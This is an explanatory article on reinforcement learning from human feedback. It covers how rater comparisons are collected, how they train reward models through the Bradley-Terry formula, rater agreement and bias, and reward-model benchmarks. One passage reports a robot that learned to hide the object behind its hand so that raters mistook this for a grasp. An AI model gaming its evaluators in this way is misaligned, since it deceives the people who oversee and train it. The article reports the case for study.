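# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: rater comparisons, reward models and hard-to-specify judgements

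## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what problem does it solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. For a chatbot, these are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads two or more answers to the same question and picks the best. A second model learns from those choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained with it.

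### What a base model does with a question

Every such chatbot starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or chunk of a word) in a text. Developers typically train it on trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. The model writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

When given a question, a base model continues the text, and the continuation may not be an answer. Lambert's example uses the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moved on to John McCain, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model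 further, wrote "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006" and added the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the right name, but only the second is something you would want from an assistant.

Asked "What is the capital of France?", a base model might respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if continuing a quiz. (Newer base models do this less, because developers now mix better data into the late stages of their training.) In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and making the model bigger doesn't change that. Developers address this mismatch with post-training, which includes RLHF and everything else they do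 to a model after the base stage.

### The three steps

The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and the answer is what the model writes back. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and it needs a policy and a reward. Lambert explains both with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The policy is the thermostat's rule for turning the heater on or off at a given temperature. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the rule is close to random and the temperature swings. Over many trials, the learning algorithm shifts the rule towards the choices that brought reward.

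For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every answer it could write to a prompt. The reward is usually one number for the whole answer. But where does the number come from? "Within two degrees of 70" fits on one line, and nobody has a comparable line for "a good answer". Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with this in three steps when they built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and their recipe became the standard one:

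1. Imitate examples. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model trains to predict those answers token by token, just as it earlier predicted web text. This is supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT's set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Learn a reward model from comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt and people, the raters, say which they prefer. A separate model trains on these choices to give an answer a number, higher when people would be likelier to prefer it. This set had 33,000 prompts.
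3. Train against the reward model. The fine-tuned model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. This took 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all.

Developers can then go round again, collecting new comparisons on the improved model and training a new reward model on them.

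Stopping after supervised fine-tuning, the imitation step, would take far fewer resources, but imitation has two limitations. First, it pushes the model towards one particular answer per prompt, without showing which of two decent answers is better or which kinds of answer to avoid. Comparisons provide this information because they cover whole answers, including bad ones. The second limitation is subtler. OpenAI (2022) noted when it announced ChatGPT that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, which differs from what the person writing the example knows. A model that imitates a well-informed writer may therefore learn to make confident statements that it has no basis for.

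### Goals that people can recognise but not write down

The method was developed with robots and video games in mind, before it was used for chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to define a well-scrambled egg in those terms. A rough formula is risky because a system trained hard on it may learn to satisfy the formula without scrambling the egg well.

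One existing solution was for a person to demonstrate the task for the machine to imitate, but this only works for tasks people can do, and it is hard to demonstrate movement for a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape. Another was for a person to watch the machine and reward it directly, but this takes too much of the person's time when training needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead used a person's judgements to train a model to predict them, and used the model's predictions as rewards.

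In their best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip. It began by moving at random. Every so often, the software showed a person two clips of its movements, each one to two seconds long, and the person chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network fitted a reward function to all the choices so far, while the robot trained on the latest version of that function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The clips add up to between half an hour and an hour, so the person saw roughly one percent of that practice.

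The OpenAI team also tried writing the reward by hand, which took two hours. They arrived at a formula of this form:

reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward slide)

The formula did produce a backflip, but the team described it as much less elegant. No term in the formula describes a clean landing, and it is hard to see how to write one, although a person watching the clips can easily recognise a clean landing.

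The backflip is limited evidence, because the researchers both gave the feedback and judged how elegant the result was.

Better evidence comes from tasks that already have a reward function, which the researchers hid from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons, mostly from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, the system typically came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The system trained on human feedback did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. At Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips are confusing to watch.

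*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the same work, stresses that the design separates learning the goal from learning how to reach it, so the person has to supply only the goal. This also means that the method can fail when the person misjudges what they see. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot that was meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. The team added visual cues to help the raters judge depth.

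### From backflips to chatbots

Good answers, like good backflips, are easier to recognize than to specify. Lambert's (2026) lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, give two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. In one, the Apollo program culminates in a successful lunar landing. In the other, people build a special rocket, and two astronauts walk around and come home safely. Both are accurate and would pass a fact-checking program, but most adults would see at once which one to read to the child.

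Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). Raters picked the best of four continuations of a text, and 5,000 such choices were enough to give GPT-2, an early language model, an upbeat or a vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred the upbeat results to the untuned model's 88% of the time, and the descriptive ones 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 choices and went less well, because raters favoured summaries that lifted whole sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy. Style needed far fewer choices, though "upbeat" is a very simple style. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with more closely supervised raters in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). Their model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), trained with human feedback, beat one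 with 12 billion that had only imitated human summaries. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed in, and raters clearly preferred it to GPT-3, the model it was built on. ChatGPT followed later that year, using the same methods with conversations added to the data.

### Where the method stands in late 2026

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to train on. A reward model predicts what people will prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer. For some tasks, a program can check the output instead, by comparing the final answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one or by running code through its tests, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Lambert and colleagues named this method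 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in late 2024, in their work on Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular with its R1 model in January 2025.

Where such a check exists, the case for using it is strong. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model's developers chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because a program could check every training prompt. They therefore didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have overwhelmed the training signal. RLHF is still needed for qualities that no program can test, such as the tone of a condolence letter. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about verifiable rewards, says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form and preference training teaches taste. Lambert likewise recommends RLHF for the style of language and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

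In practice, developers combine the methods. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then roughly 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's final training stage for R1 used both checkable reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then train a single model to match them all.

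Some researchers have concluded from this division of labour that preference training is a finishing touch. The "superficial alignment hypothesis", from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from its base training, and that later training mostly selects a format for talking to users. Lambert thinks this understates the effect of post-training. He points to OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training. That large gain came from post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much preference training contributed. A method that works mainly on style is still well suited to improving humour, taste and tone.

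The companies behind the leading models have not published their full post-training recipes, so it is hard to say how much human judgement still goes into them. In slides from March 2026, Lambert described human preferences as evolving far more slowly than the rest of the field and out of the industry's "central gaze", and noted that much of the feedback now comes from AI models. That summer, in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert guessed that developers still use some human preference data but that synthetic data has a much bigger role. Lambert also said that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

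## How are comparisons collected from raters?

Each comparison starts with a prompt. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's Playground web page. OpenAI repeatedly told these users that it might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out near-duplicates and personal details. This gave them 26,584 customer prompts for the reward model, and their raters wrote another 6,623. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach.

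### From prompt to stored record

OpenAI's models, most of which had been fine-tuned only with supervised learning, wrote four to nine answers to each prompt. A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in many different ways.

The rater first assessed the answers one at a time, giving each a mark from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contained violence or gave harmful advice. On the next screen they ranked the answers from best to worst, putting answers of similar quality in the same rank.

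Software then broke the ranking into pairs. K answers make K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, so a ranking of four answers gives 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. By this arithmetic, 33,000 prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Ranking saves reading, because a rater who judged 36 pairs separately would read 72 texts instead of nine. OpenAI then dropped the ties and recorded each remaining pair as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

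When raters compared answers to train InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the more helpful answer was harmful or untrue. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about. Using these priorities in training would have meant teaching the model when to refuse requests, and OpenAI left those design decisions for later.

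Raters also had to guess what the customer wanted, since they usually hadn't written the prompt themselves. For borderline cases in the evaluations, OpenAI's rule of thumb was that raters should choose the answer they would prefer to get from an assistant helping them with the same task.

### Why ask for comparisons and not marks?

OpenAI was already collecting marks out of seven, which could serve directly as a reward. But one rater's 5 may be another's 6, and a short scale can't separate two answers that are both good.

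*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides data on the second problem, because Nvidia's raters both marked answers from 1 to 5 and compared them. The two kinds of judgement were strongly correlated (0.90). But when two answers had the same mark for helpfulness, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons add the most when both answers are competent and differ in finer ways, as with the two accurate explanations of the moon landing.

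A comparison loses some information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the preferred answer may not be good, only less wrong than the other.

### Two other designs

Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts in live conversation with the model (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). The rater typed a message, saw two answers, marked a preference on a scale between them and continued the conversation from the preferred answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer each time.

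Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant, but gave them worked examples. One was a question about introducing a new dog to the household cat. A good answer advised introducing them slowly and giving each animal its own safe space. Anthropic told raters not to reward an answer that cited an invented statistic about pet owners, or one in which the model claimed to have a son who was the family's expert on animals. Even so, the researchers didn't expect raters to check facts much, and they noticed that raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

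Nvidia used a much more controlled process for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers independently and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words.

The guidelines ranked the criteria for choosing an answer, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. For example, if the question was who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that named Spain but got the date and city wrong would beat one that named England and got both right. Length and complexity of language normally counted only between otherwise equal answers. Humour and charm were not listed, so a rater who valued them had to count them under helpfulness.

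Nvidia then cleaned the scores, which ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. It kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if even these were more than 2 apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. If three raters give −1, +1 and +1, the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0. Nvidia didn't train its reward models on zeros, so it would leave out this pair even though two of the three raters preferred the second answer. Wang and colleagues treat a large spread as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. That is sensible for computer code, but for jokes the same filter removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

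| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Mostly customers | Raters, in live chat | Public chatbot conversations |
| Answers per prompt | 4 to 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Judgement | Ranking, ties allowed | 8-point scale, no tie | 6-point scale, no tie |
| Raters | About 40 contractors | About 30 regulars and a wider pool | Over 6,400 |
| Size | 33,000 prompts | About 160,000 comparisons | 40,476 pairs |

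### Strength of preference

Another common format is a 5-point scale: A much better, A better, tie, B better, B much better. A scale with an even number of points, like Anthropic's eight-point scale, has no tie option, so raters have to favor one response.

Developers usually discard most of this detail. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the rater had chosen the weakest preference available, and gave all the others equal weight, whether the rater found one answer moderately better or far better.

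The strength of a preference does carry information. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities had people compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, on a 5-point scale. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again. They chose the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% for pairs where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". The test was small and counted a second verdict of "about the same" as a change, but slight preferences still seem rather unstable. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences, which also removed the close calls between two decent answers.

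### How often do raters agree?

OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 72.6% agreement implies that p is about 0.84 and that roughly one choice in six is a mistake. However, many pairs may not have a better answer.

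Better raters might not have agreed much more often. Raters in a second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed on only about 73% of pairs.

Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed less often, about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. They had not selected raters for agreement, which they found a misleading guide to quality because raters who discussed harder topics scored lower on it. They picked their regular raters by reading the conversations and looking for sophistication and variety. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from Anthropic's dataset, and their choices matched the original ones only 56.1% of the time.

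Nvidia reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for agreement between raters. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements most. Wang and colleagues attribute the score partly to strict recruitment and partly to removing outlying scores and disputed pairs. The score can't be compared with the percentages that other projects report.

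Several groups have tried to separate good raters from bad ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) attributes poor ratings to exhaustion and lack of expertise more than to bad intentions, and proposes monitoring raters and giving them incentives for quality. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes an algorithm that jointly estimates each rater's reliability and the true preference for each pair, refining both in repeated rounds. The algorithm assumes that a true preference exists, so where there isn't one, a rater with unusual taste will look unreliable.

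*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a check that compares raters only with themselves. It measures how much a person's ratings vary within one theme of harmful content, relative to how much they vary overall. Someone whose ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes may have no settled view. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so some of the variation could reflect good judgement.

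### Who the raters are, and what the data cost

OpenAI hired its contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who wrote good answers to delicate prompts and who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, aiming for at least 75% agreement on each. The researchers' judgement therefore shaped the data through the choice of raters. Among the 19 raters who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

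Anthropic used workers based in the United States, after finding that data from an international pool looked worse in spot checks. Nvidia's raters came from 77 countries and regions, and the mix varied by task. Americans made up 57% of those who rated general prompts but 25% of those who rated code. Another 35% of the code raters came from India and Egypt.

Much less is public about the raters behind later commercial models. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, OpenAI gave no such details for GPT-4 or its follow-up work.

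Most large buyers go through vendors, who recruit and manage the raters. Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The early batches are for calibration, and the buyer often has to discard much of them. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model. He also says some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

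Pay varies with expertise. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour. In the Reboot essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the writer's father signs up with Scale AI after hearing of an advertised rate of $80 an hour for people with PhDs. Rates that high are for expert work such as mathematical reasoning, and ordinary comparisons probably pay much less.

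### Why the answers should come from the current model

Developers want weekly deliveries of comparisons because the model keeps changing. A reward model trained only on a weak model's answers learns to tell bad answers from mediocre ones, but it will later have to tell good answers from very good ones. Writing style also differs between models. Developers therefore try to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one. They call this on-policy data.

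The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's dataset used answers from an early model not yet trained with RLHF. For the next 52,000, the system typically generated 16 candidate answers and used a reward model to select the best ones to show raters. The last 22,000 used answers from models that Anthropic retrained about once a week, for five weeks, on the comparisons gathered so far.

Raters clearly preferred the models from these weekly rounds. The team ran another experiment with datasets of equal size to check that the gain didn't come only from having more data. Bai and colleagues say their raters probably got better during the project, which makes the benefit of fresh answers harder to isolate.

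Public datasets can't keep up with new models in the same way. Nvidia chose the 17 models for HelpSteer3-Preference in August 2024, so anyone who uses the dataset to train a newer model is relying on judgements of older models' responses. Lambert wrote in 2026 that no open model had been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Many smaller teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data.

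### Feedback from ordinary users

Companies can also collect feedback from their users. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asks which is better, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each prompt and record which one the user picks.

Unlike paid raters, users know what they meant by the prompt. But they have no instructions or training, and they may be given a poor choice. Lambert shows a pair he got from ChatGPT in which the two answers were almost the same. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges a single answer instead of comparing two. Some training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, can learn directly from these single verdicts. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company trains on its users' choices or only uses them to see which of two models people like better.

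Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should be the one to judge the answers, a question he credits to the researcher John Schulman. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, since people may favour answers that agree with what they have just said, but it would make live conversations like Anthropic's impractical.

### How presentation sways the choice

Raters may favour an answer because of its position on the screen. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* found a 5.1% difference in preference between the first and second positions. The difference is small, and it may have arisen because stronger models wrote more of the answers in one position.

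The opening words of an answer can matter too. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) put short phrases about gender or race in front of answers and checked how reward models' scores changed. With reward models trained on comparisons from online forums, the female prefix did better than the male one, and having no prefix did worst. With those trained on Anthropic's data, having no prefix did best. The pattern held across several models and changed with the dataset, so it probably came from the data. The experiment tested reward models, not people, so it can't show that raters favoured either group.

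*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the set-up affects people's choices. Changing the interface and the training people received systematically shifted the preferences they expressed, although the underlying reward stayed the same. The tasks involved sequences of decisions, not written answers. Nvidia's data may show a similar effect for text. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer "better", while those from another vendor, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". But Translated's raters worked on prompts in other languages, which may have been easier, so the vendors' training is only one possible cause.

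Wu tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and then explained their decisions. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly calls Lucifer a planet.

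This is weaker evidence against comparisons than it looks. In ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers, so the stored choice is the one the rater made. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. The experiment casts more doubt on the written justifications that projects like Nvidia's collect, because people can evidently write a convincing reason for a choice they never made.

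### Raters who ask an AI

A rater paid by the task can save time by pasting both answers into a chatbot and asking which is better. The dataset then records the chatbot's preference as a human one.

Nvidia let raters use search engines but prohibited AI tools. Such a ban is hard to enforce, and checking for agreement may not catch the people who break it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers in the United States sorted texts into categories, with copying and pasting disabled to prevent chatbot use. The workers agreed with other human coders less than language models did. If the same is true of comparisons, a rater who secretly uses a chatbot could agree with other raters more than an honest one does. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) offers a method for finding unreliable raters without knowing the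 right answers, and tests it on data that includes comparisons of chatbot answers. The unreliable raters in those tests were simulated, so it is still unclear how well the method detects real ones.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of reward models, let raters consult ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models under strict guidelines that varied with how objective and how controversial the question was. Language models checked the objective pairs in batches beforehand, but a person still read the answers. The paper gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those the rater couldn't decide, which probably made the labels more reliable but left fewer comparisons that depend on taste.

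## How do comparisons become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, but a comparison records only which of two answers a rater preferred. Developers usually convert comparisons into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments where judges compare items in pairs. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s, for tournaments. The model gives each item a hidden strength p, a positive number. A judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), so an item of strength 3 is picked over an item of strength 1 with probability 3/4.

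Reward models use the same formula on a different scale. They replace the strength p with exp(r), where r is a score that can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives the standard form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any gap z between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

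### Two jokes about a printer

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a printer and the model writes two. Joke A is "My printer can smell a deadline." Joke B is "Why did the printer see a doctor? It had a paper jam." A hundred raters compare them and 70 choose A.

The best-fitting scores are the ones that make these choices most probable. If P is the probability of choosing A, the probability of the observed choices is P⁷⁰ × (1 − P)³⁰, which is highest at P = 0.7. Running the sigmoid backwards then gives the gap:

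r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the data, and so do 10.85 and 10, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on another scale, where this difference is about 147 points.

Gaps also add up. If 60 of 100 raters prefer joke B to joke C, that gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Adding it to the gap between A and B means A should lead C by about 1.25. The model therefore predicts that 78% of raters would choose A over C, although nobody has compared them.

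Most pairs of answers in real preference datasets get only one or a few verdicts, and the reward model will later have to score answers that no rater has seen. So developers train a neural network to compute the score from the text of the prompt and the answer, instead of estimating a separate score for each answer as a chess federation does for each player. This lets the network use evidence from thousands of other pairs.

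### The loss, and one step of training

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network currently is, called the loss. For each comparison, the network's two scores imply a probability that the rater would choose as they did: σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Good scores make the whole dataset of choices probable. Multiplying thousands of probabilities gives an impossibly small number, so developers add up their logarithms instead, and flip the sign so that lower is better. The loss for one comparison is then:

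loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. In the printer joke example, training without the logarithm would maximise the average probability of the raters' choices, 0.7P + 0.3(1 − P), which equals 0.3 + 0.4P. This keeps rising until P reaches 1, so the network would learn to predict that everybody prefers joke A. With the logarithm, the best value of P stays at 0.7.

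Now take a network that starts out wrong. It scores joke A at 0.2 and joke B at 0.5, and the first rater chooses A. The gap is −0.3, so the network gave the rater's choice a probability of only 43%. The loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each by an amount proportional to the probability the network gave to the other outcome, here 0.57. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.29:

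| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Score of joke A (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Score of joke B (rejected) | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Probability of the rater's choice | 43% | 57% |
| Loss | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The next rater who picks A will push the scores apart by less, because the network now gives that choice a higher probability. A rater who picks B will push them back together. When the gap reaches 0.85, the 70 raters who pick A each push the scores apart with a force of 0.3, and the 30 who pick B each push them together with a force of 0.7. Both sides total 21, so the pushes balance.

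This example changes the scores directly. Real training adjusts the network's parameters, which changes the scores of other answers too. If raters often prefer dry one-liners to puns, one-liners outside the dataset will also score higher. The network can pick up accidental patterns in the same way, such as a tendency for the longer answer to be preferred.

### Inside the network

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and the last layer converts this into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single number.

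The model takes the prompt and answer together as input, and the new layer normally uses the hidden state at the last token. Lambert explains that only this position has information about the whole answer, because these models process text from left to right. The same network scores each answer in a pair separately, so it needs pairs only during training and can later score a single answer.

A reward model built from a trained language model already represents grammar, facts and perhaps what a pun is. OpenAI started from its supervised fine-tuned model. It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the chatbot had 175 billion, because a reward model of the larger size would have needed more computing power and could be unstable to train.

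The choice of starting model matters a good deal. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models from different starting models and data. Those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family that is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than Llama-based reward models ten times their size. It seems plausible that a starting model that is better at jokes would also make a better judge of them, but nobody has shown whether it does.

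Reasoning tasks sometimes need other designs. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token, the probability that the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Both need correctness labels. The only label for a joke is which one people preferred, so the ordinary design, trained on comparisons, suits jokes better.

### Why OpenAI kept each ranking together

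Each ranking of four to nine answers gave OpenAI between 6 and 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together and trained on them in random order, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times.

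OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The network scores each of the nine answers once, uses those scores to compute the loss for all 36 pairs, averages the losses and makes one update. This takes much less computing, and the reward model became clearly better at predicting choices it hadn't trained on. Averaging also keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting more than a prompt with four.

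Most developers still train reward models on their data only once, to avoid overfitting. But Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best reward models on the data twice.

### What a score leaves out

The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. OpenAI used this freedom to shift its reward model's scores so that answers written by its raters averaged zero. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, their comparisons also don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Adding 5 to the score of every printer joke, and nothing to the score of any condolence letter, would leave the loss unchanged. If a joke scores 2.1 and a letter scores 1.3, the comparisons are no evidence that the joke is the better piece of writing.

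If raters split 52 to 48 between two jokes, the gap between the jokes' rewards is 0.08, whether both are very funny or both are dreadful. The model can learn that the funny pair is better only from comparisons that link good jokes to bad ones. A dataset where both answers are usually competent has few such comparisons.

The formula also assumes that all choices fit on one scale. Suppose 60% of raters prefer joke A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This can happen even if every rater is consistent, and no set of scores can reproduce it. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three jokes the same score and wrongly predicts a 50% split for every pair. A 70–30 split between A and B may come from a hundred people who all lean slightly towards A or from two groups with opposite tastes, and the fitted gap between their scores is 0.85 in both cases.

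Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object to reducing an answer to one number for this reason. Their reward model starts from random noise and refines it, as image generators do, to produce a spread of possible scores for each answer, which can have several peaks. It averaged 66.2 across six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for an older model that used the same data and underlying network. The spread also gives some warning of errors. Dropping the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the most uncertain verdicts raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. Most developers still use a single number, which is simpler and is enough for standard reinforcement learning.

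### How often reward models predict the choice

The basic test of a reward model is to show it comparisons it hasn't trained on and count how often the answer the rater preferred gets the higher score. OpenAI split its InstructGPT raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups they had trained on and 69.6% by raters in the group left out. The small drop suggests the models had learned something more general than the habits of particular raters, although OpenAI had screened all the raters by the same criteria.

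InstructGPT's reward model predicted raters' choices about 72% of the time. No model can predict every choice when raters disagree, and OpenAI's raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If the raters are interchangeable, that agreement rate implies a maximum accuracy between 73% and 84%. The maximum is 84% if all pairs are equally difficult, and 73% if some pairs are obvious to everyone and raters choose at random on the rest. The reward model may therefore have been close to the maximum or more than ten points below it.

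Later tests mostly avoid this problem by using pairs where one answer is better by a firmer standard. The first widely used test, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Leading models soon scored above 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on it shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores were not fully independent.

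RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. For most, the reward model has to give the one good answer a higher score than three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. When Malik and colleagues published their results, the leader was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, at 84.1% overall:

| Domain | What the reward model has to do | Leader's score |
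|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoid answers with factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Find the answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Find the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | Prefer a refusal where the chatbot should refuse | 96.7 |
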